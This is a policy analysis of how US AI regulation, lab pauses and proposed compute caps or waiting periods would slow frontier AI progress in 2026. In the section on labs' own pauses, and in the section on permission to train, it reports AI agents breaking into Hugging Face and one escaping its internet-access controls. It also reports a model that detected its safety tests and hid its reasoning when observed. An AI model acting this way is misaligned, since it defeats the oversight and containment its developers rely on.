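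A bill could pass as part of legislation that Trump needs, such as government funding. Republicans could also change their minds, since 66% of registered voters in an October survey wanted more AI regulation. The Cato Institute, which favours light regulation, expects the veto to leave room only for narrow bills and welcomes that.

Investors reacted more strongly than this arithmetic would suggest. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 5.56%, its largest drop in 19 months, according to *Democrats' election win spooks AI investors, hammering stocks* (2026). NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) attributes the loss of more than $2 trillion in market value to fear of a crackdown on AI and data centres.

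The result of an event study of these losses would depend heavily on the dates chosen. Shares had risen the day before, when investors already knew that Democrats had won, so a two-day window would give a smaller loss. News of a security scandal at Nvidia had also broken the week before. More importantly, investors seem to have worried mostly about limits on data centres. Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has pledged to stop new ones in her state. The share prices are therefore weak evidence of the cost of safety rules for models.

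### Frontier growth under each policy

The table uses Epoch AI's scores for successive leading models to calculate how fast the frontier grew while federal policy changed.

| Interval | Federal policy during the interval | ECI growth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o1 (March 2023 to December 2024) | Biden's order from October 2023 | 9.5 points a year |
| o1 to GPT-5 (to August 2025) | Revocation in January 2025 | 11 points a year |
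| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro (to April 2026) | Order against state laws in December 2025 | 16.5 points a year |
| GPT-5.5 Pro to GPT-6 Astra (to September 2026) | Voluntary testing and the Fable 5 suspension in June 2026 | 12 points a year |

Epoch AI dates the acceleration in capability growth to April 2024, about six months after Biden signed his order and nine months before Trump revoked it. The interval with the order therefore includes the slow months before the acceleration. Growth was slowest in that interval and rose after the revocation, which an opponent of regulation could cite as evidence against the order. A regression with a break at the signing would suggest that the order sped up AI. A regression with a break at the revocation would compare a partly slow period with an entirely fast one, and would attribute to the revocation a change that came before it.

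Reasoning models, the most likely cause of much of the faster growth, also arrived while Biden's order was in force, so the order did not prevent a major advance. They might have come sooner without it, although a reporting requirement is unlikely to have delayed them.

The order was also in force for only about fifteen months, which is too short for a moderate effect to show. With the error sizes used earlier for the ECI, the smallest slowdown that would be statistically significant over that period is about 3.4 points a year, or roughly 40% of the pace of 8 points a year before April 2024. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes seven new leading scores a year, and GPT-4 held the lead alone for the first months of the order.

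The later intervals are shorter and noisier. A one-point revision to either score in the last row would change its growth rate by 2.7 points a year, more than half the difference between the last two rows. A model's release also comes months after the decisions that shaped it. GPT-5 appeared under Trump, but OpenAI must have done some of the research behind it under Biden.

Presidents also change other policies that affect how much computing power a lab can buy, such as equipment taxes and chip export controls, so even a clear rise or fall in growth in January 2025 would have been hard to attribute to the revocation. The absence of a clear change is also weak evidence that regulation does not slow progress, because the only federal rule the comparison tests was a reporting requirement.

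### Whether uncertainty costs more than rules

Frequent policy reversals could do harm that no single policy would. In an April 2026 Brookings Institution commentary, Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen argue that firms invest less when they can't tell what the rules are or how officials will enforce them. They consider this uncertainty far more disruptive than regulation. They criticize Trump's December order on the same grounds, because it threatened state laws without replacing them.

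Their evidence comes mostly from other industries. In medical technology, firms with the first device in a new category spent about a third longer in the American approval process than firms that followed. The delay shrank when regulators issued objective guidance. This supports the argument, but a first device is also harder to assess, regardless of guidance. Another study they cite concerns uncertainty about monetary policy, which works through borrowing costs and is only loosely related to AI law.

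The theory that uncertainty delays investment is stronger than this evidence. Ben Bernanke showed in 1983 that a company that expects to learn something important soon has a reason to postpone an investment it can't undo. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later treated the right to wait as an option with its own value.

Suppose a lab can build a data centre for $10 billion. It will be worth $16 billion if Congress passes light rules and $6 billion if it passes strict ones, and each outcome is equally likely. If the lab builds now, its expected profit in billions is

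0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 6 − 10 = 1

If it waits a year for the vote, it builds only under light rules. At a 10% discount rate, the expected profit is

0.5 × (16 − 10) ÷ 1.1 = 2.7

The lab should wait, even though building now would be profitable on average. If Congress had announced light rules at the start, the lab would have built immediately.

The Brookings claim does not hold in every version of this example. If Congress had announced the strict rules, the lab would never have built, which is worse for capability than a year's delay. Uncertainty therefore slows capability progress more than a mild rule would, but less than a severe one. If the possible outcomes were $15 billion and $12 billion, the lab would build under either, and waiting would only delay its profit.

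Competition further weakens the case for waiting, because a lab that opens its data centre a year late may lose customers to a rival. In the first example, waiting pays only if the late data centre is still worth more than $12.2 billion under light rules. If it is worth only $12 billion, the expected profit from waiting falls to $0.9 billion, and the lab should build now.

Actual spending fits the competitive version better. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. They made these plans when the December order had put the state laws in doubt and Congress had not yet settled on a national standard. *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) reports that even after the midterms, analysts expected AI capital spending to stay strong in 2027.

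Record spending counts against the claim that uncertainty is holding back the frontier, but it does not refute it, since spending might have been higher under settled rules. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen also expect small firms to suffer most because large ones can change course more easily, and these four companies are among the largest in the world. Uncertainty could therefore harm ordinary start-ups without visibly affecting Microsoft's capital spending.

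Uncertainty about executive power may be a greater concern for the leading labs. No compliance department could have prepared for the Fable 5 suspension. The Cato Institute wants any law on frontier safety to set a clear threshold for government action and to make officials persuade a judge before they shut a model down. It cites an Anthropic draft that defines catastrophic risk as contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Such a law would make a shutdown more predictable, though it would also give the government a power it does not clearly have now.

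### Regulation in forecasts of AI progress

The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of when AI will reach certain capabilities, assumes that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. A reader who thinks that governments may intervene has to add regulation as a separate scenario. The overall forecast is then a weighted average,

P(t) = p₁F₁(t) + p₂F₂(t) + …

where P(t) is the probability of reaching the capability by date t, each p is the probability of one policy scenario, and each F is the forecast if that scenario happens.

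At 14 ECI points a year, a capability 28 points above the present frontier is two years away. Suppose there is a 95% chance that any new rules do not affect research and a 5% chance that strict rules cut growth by a quarter. Strict rules would delay the capability by eight months, from 24 months to 32. The average delay would be only 12 days, and the most likely date would not change. With a 40% chance of strict rules, the average delay would be more than three months. These probabilities are only illustrative, but they show that the forecast depends much more on the chance of strict rules than on exactly how much mild rules slow progress.

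The likelihood of each policy scenario also depends on progress itself, because alarming jumps in capability make strict rules most likely on the fastest paths. Adding the same delay to every path would therefore overstate the delay on slow paths and understate it on fast ones.

A forecast that extrapolates the recent trend already includes any slowdown caused by laws in force. Subtracting that slowdown separately would count it twice.

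A strict federal law is unlikely before January 2029 unless Trump signs it or many Republicans change sides. At its present pace, the frontier would gain about 28 points from January 2027 to January 2029, more than the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. States could act sooner. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, and they won full control of six more state governments in November.

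## Rules strong enough to slow capability progress

None of the AI laws in force limits how much computing power a lab may put into research, or how soon it may use a new model to build the next one. Several proposals from 2026 would. Supporters call this approach "pacing the frontier", after an open letter in July in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, reach a given level of capability. A rule that only delays releases does not meet that definition.

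### Permission to train

In June 2026, Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Models above a compute threshold would undergo mandatory outside tests for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release or reverse it. The lab could presumably still use the model for its own research, so the rule would mostly delay customers' access.

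Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), goes further. He rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable" but outlines five principles for federal legislation. One would let the government block training and internal use as well as release. Companies would also have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally.

A licence requirement for training slows frontier progress only if officials refuse licences or take a long time to grant them. Suppose an agency refused to license one model generation in four until the lab fixed a fault, and each fix took 13 weeks. If all work on the next model stopped meanwhile, the average generation would take about 29 weeks instead of 26. If every leading lab were delayed this much, growth would fall from 14 ECI points a year to 12.4. No published estimate of the likely refusal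 rate seems to exist.

A refusal also requires convincing evidence of danger, which is getting harder to obtain. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra recognized about half of its safety tests as tests. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when the testers told it that someone was reading. The testers said they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

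Amodei prefers to slow the frontier by blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a qualified agency such as CAISSI would set the thresholds, but that Amodei's essay proposes no values. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he favours this approach over compute limits because it rewards companies for building safer technology. The delay could range from none, for a lab with good safeguards, to indefinite, for a lab that couldn't build them.

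Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the blocking power but thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable, because nobody can yet assess these risks well. His group, the AI Futures Project, would rather limit the computing power used for research, which an auditor can count.

Protection against theft may be the safeguard Congress is most likely to demand before training. Wiblin argues in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that neither party likes the possibility that China is stealing model weights, and that legislation could make companies fix this before they train more powerful models.

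Wiblin also sees signs, though less clear, that large majorities support "kill switches", the idea named in the AI Kill Switch Act. An emergency power to switch off a model slows research only if officials use it on a model that researchers depend on. The export-control letter of June 2026 briefly cut off Anthropic's foreign staff from such a model.

### Limits on computing power

Current compute thresholds trigger paperwork, but a cap would forbid training runs above a set size. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent the creation of superintelligence, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs and track AI chips to verify compliance. The draft would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence.

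The ban on research matters because a cap on training runs alone would still allow progress. A lab that found another way to get a better model from less training compute, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-5, could keep improving its models for some time without exceeding the cap.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's computing that goes into capability research at 15% from January 2027. The cap would cover experiments, data generation, training, and the AI agents that help with any of these. In their illustrative example, a lab with no limit uses 64% of its computing for such research and 19% to serve customers. Another 2% serves customers but also feeds back into training. They roughly estimate that the cap would delay the "intelligence explosion", when AI research rapidly speeds itself up, by a year.

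A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Going from 66% to 15% cuts research computing by a factor of 4.4. Because the cap is a share of the company's total computing, research computing would still grow as the company bought more chips. If the total doubled every year, research computing would regain its old level after about two years. If the total grew fivefold a year, as computing for the largest training runs did until 2025, the recovery would take eleven months. Progress would slow sharply at first and then recover, leaving a long one-off delay. To slow growth permanently, regulators would have to keep lowering the share.

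The initial slowdown would be large enough to measure. With the parameters from the French patent study, cutting research spending by that much would reduce growth from 14 ECI points a year to between 4.5 and 6.7, a slowdown of at least 7 points. A slowdown of 4.6 points would be statistically significant with one year of data. The French companies are a poor guide to AI labs, but even half the estimated effect would be detectable within two years.

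Limits on data centres would restrict computing power for everyone, including customers. Senator Bernie Sanders and other members of Congress have called for a moratorium on new ones, and Texas's governor-elect has promised to stop them in her state. Companies could build in other states or abroad, or move chips from customers to research. In Larsen and Dean's example, customers use 19% of a company's computing, and moving half of that to research would raise research computing by about 15%. For a company whose computing doubles every year, that is less than three months of growth. A long national freeze would therefore slow the labs, but only after the data centres already under construction open. The closest real case is Moonshot, which expects to wait a year or more between major releases if it loses the chips it rents overseas.

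### Waiting periods

Amodei's fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. For 60 to 90 days after developing a much more capable model, a lab could not use it to improve the capabilities of later frontier models, though safety work could continue. An agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version on itself.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes a version that an auditor could check. During training, a lab saves copies of the model called checkpoints. It would send the auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights, and then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the wait ended. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a harmful model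 already causing damage.

The lab could keep training the same model during the wait. annawang decided against blocking further training because developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Labs would also accumulate ideas that they could apply all at once when the block ended.

AI Futures has published most of the estimates of what such rules would do. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the group's model separately. The estimates for waiting periods assume that labs comply the whole time AI is taking over AI research.

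| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
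| 15% cap on research computing | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

Gould and Bostock explain that a wait has a limited effect because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. The wait still delays superintelligence by about twice its own length, presumably because each late model also delays its successor.

The earlier METR figures imply that researchers without any AI help would work about 37% more slowly. At the present pace, they would therefore lose at most 22 days to a 60-day wait in each 26-week generation, and growth would fall from 14 ECI points a year to no less than about 12.5. The true loss would be much smaller, because they would still have the previous model. Even the maximum loss of about 1.5 points a year is slightly below the 1.6 points that would be significant after two years.

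These estimates are uncertain, and Lifland describes them as the medians of wide distributions. They all depend on how much AI speeds up AI research, so if it helps less than the model assumes, a waiting period will also have less effect. The small numbers are more credible because the AI Futures Project, which produced them, wants AI research paused as soon as possible and has no reason to understate what a rule would achieve.

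In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs must slow capability gains so that risk prevention can keep up. He suggested that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the waiting period he proposed would gain less time than that.

Lifland and colleagues have suggested a stricter version that would slow progress more, allowing only models trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge compute caps to be as good as this kind of lag or slightly better, and would combine the two if politics allowed. The cap would slow research immediately, and the lag would matter more as AI did more of the work.

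Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and Zvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he opposes broad preemption. A state such as California could then require a longer wait, but a lab might avoid it by moving the research elsewhere.

### What the labs' own pauses cost

No government has tried any of these designs, but OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted their own work in 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past the controls on its internet access. OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing that gave its most capable models access to tools, and it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

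If every lab had lost two weeks of progress, the frontier would have fallen half an ECI point behind. OpenAI's pauses covered only some kinds of training at one company, and OpenAI did not say it had stopped all its research. GPT-6.2 Astra later tied Claude Fable 5.2 at the top of the index, so any progress OpenAI lost did not keep it from sharing the lead.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's announcement that it had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

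If the whole delay carried through to capability, the loss would be 1.6 ECI points. Lifland's model gives a loss of only two to three days, or about a tenth of a point, because other work continued, though he thinks this is slightly too low. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not stop its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up some of the lost time but not all of it. A law that postponed only the largest training runs would also let developers make up some of the lost time through smaller-scale research.

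Moving staff could matter more than the six weeks. Dozens of engineers had already moved from capability work to safety and security, and more than 100 others were to follow. If they stay there, Anthropic's research could remain slower after pretraining starts. The frontier would slow less, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind could hire more researchers in the meantime.

Outsiders can't check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knows the original November date and will know when pretraining begins. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and was moving on to their later training, as it would have done anyway. Tech Trenches accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic disclosed one of "more than a month" in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal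 risk.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This suggests investors did not see the delay as a serious setback, but the evidence is weak because index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

The longest hold of the year was on the release of Mythos, which Anthropic delayed for roughly four months, from February to June. By comparison, the government kept Fable 5 off the market for eighteen days. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost a large part of a lead of several months because of the Mythos delay.

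### Whether the prospect of law contributed

If the labs slowed down because they expected regulation, the pauses would be an effect of law even though no statute required them. The dates suggest this effect was small. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October, eight days before the election that gave Democrats control of Congress, so it had decided on the delay before the result was known. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. Both of OpenAI's pauses followed security failures, which gave the company a strong reason to pause regardless of what lawmakers were planning.

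SB 53, which is already law, may have had more influence than the prospect of a new law, because it holds OpenAI to its published safety framework. But OpenAI can rewrite the framework, and according to Rodriguez, a 2025 revision lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without them.

Political pressure also rose between the August and September pauses. By mid-September, a US senator had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and the European Commission had mentioned its power to recall models. A company that wants to influence future rules also has a reason to show restraint. Without records of the internal decisions, nobody can say how much of the September pause was a response to regulators.

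The prospect of a law can also make labs speed up. A cap that took effect a year after Congress passed it would give companies a reason to finish their largest training runs before then. If the resulting models helped with research, they could offset part of the later slowdown.

### Evasion and foreign labs

Limits on AI research need some way to detect hidden work. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that even a waiting period needs this, because a lab could use the forbidden model on unmonitored computers. The paper proposes that companies log every job on their chips, classify each one as capability research or something else, and publish the totals for an outside auditor to verify.

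A dishonest lab could label capability experiments as safety research, or use computing power outside the system. Capability work is also hard to define, since a better method for detecting a model's errors can also make the model more useful. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the web edition of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing, a lab under a 15% cap could secretly use 21% for research, which is 40% more than the law allowed. Research computing would still be at about a third of its original level.

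Algorithmic progress is a strong objection to caps on single training runs. It is a weaker objection to caps on research as a whole, because finding better algorithms takes many experiments, which would count towards the cap. Labs would still improve their methods by choosing experiments more carefully, and could use research published elsewhere.

Foreign labs limit how much an American rule can slow frontier progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese labs six to seven months behind American ones, a longer lag than Epoch AI's four-month estimate for open-weight models. The ChinaTalk article estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese labs could not follow American labs closely. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to copy.

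ChinaTalk therefore expects that limiting American labs' inputs would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. Longer release delays might preserve the real gap, because Chinese labs would have to wait longer for models to learn from. The estimates also suggest that a complete halt, the most the United States could do alone, might delay the world's frontier by roughly six to fourteen months before Chinese labs overtook American ones.

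Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. He would therefore pause research and negotiate with China, and resume slowly if the talks failed. Amodei also wants coordination with China but opposes a pause, partly because he fears that an authoritarian state would reach powerful AI first. He would pair domestic rules with tighter controls on chips and on Chinese companies' access to data centres abroad. If those controls worked, American rules could slow the frontier for longer, because Chinese companies would take longer to catch up.

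### Courts and the power to stop a model

US agencies must weigh costs and benefits before they issue a major rule, which historically means one that affects the economy by more than $100 million or $200 million a year. Benefits of AI that the public gets late or never count as costs of the rule, and harms the rule prevents count as benefits. A rule that delayed the frontier by a year would have an enormous cost, though officials could estimate it only roughly. They would have to weigh that cost against a lower chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

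This is less of an obstacle in court than it seems. A judge can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious", but the agency usually needs only to give a reason for each choice in its analysis. One financial regulation survived even though the agency described its benefits only in words. About 30% of challenged rules fail in court, mostly for reasons other than the economics, though about 90% failed during Trump's first term. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, which weakens a new AI regulator's position if Congress gives it only vague powers.

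The White House may be a bigger obstacle, because one of its offices reviews major rules before agencies issue them, and a president who opposed a slowdown could stop the rule at that stage. Congress could avoid most of these problems by writing the length of a waiting period or the size of a cap into law. Opponents could still challenge the statute on constitutional grounds, but no agency would have to justify the number. However, Congress would have to act again to change the number.

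A power to stop models is also open to abuse, as the suspension of Fable 5 under a new legal theory shows. A future administration could use licensing to punish a company it disliked or to help a rival. Amodei would limit the blocking power to defined risks and require a formal administrative process, with protection against political favouritism.

Fixed waiting periods and compute caps leave officials less room for favouritism than a licence does, because the same number applies to every lab. However, Amodei would let the agency lengthen the wait, which restores some discretion. Fixed rules also delay safe models for as long as dangerous ones.

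The benefits people lose depend heavily on how a rule is designed. Rodriguez points out that a halt to more powerful models would leave today's models in use, and that people have barely begun to exploit them. A cap on research computing could even help customers. In Larsen and Dean's example, in which capability work falls to about 20%, the share of computing that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. A moratorium on data centres would instead leave customers with less computing.

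The most serious loss would be in medicine. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, a year's delay at the frontier could lead to a great many deaths. Faster drug approval could recover some of that time. In his June essay, he notes that a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory process, and argues that regulators could shorten it by accepting AI simulations in place of some trials and animal tests.
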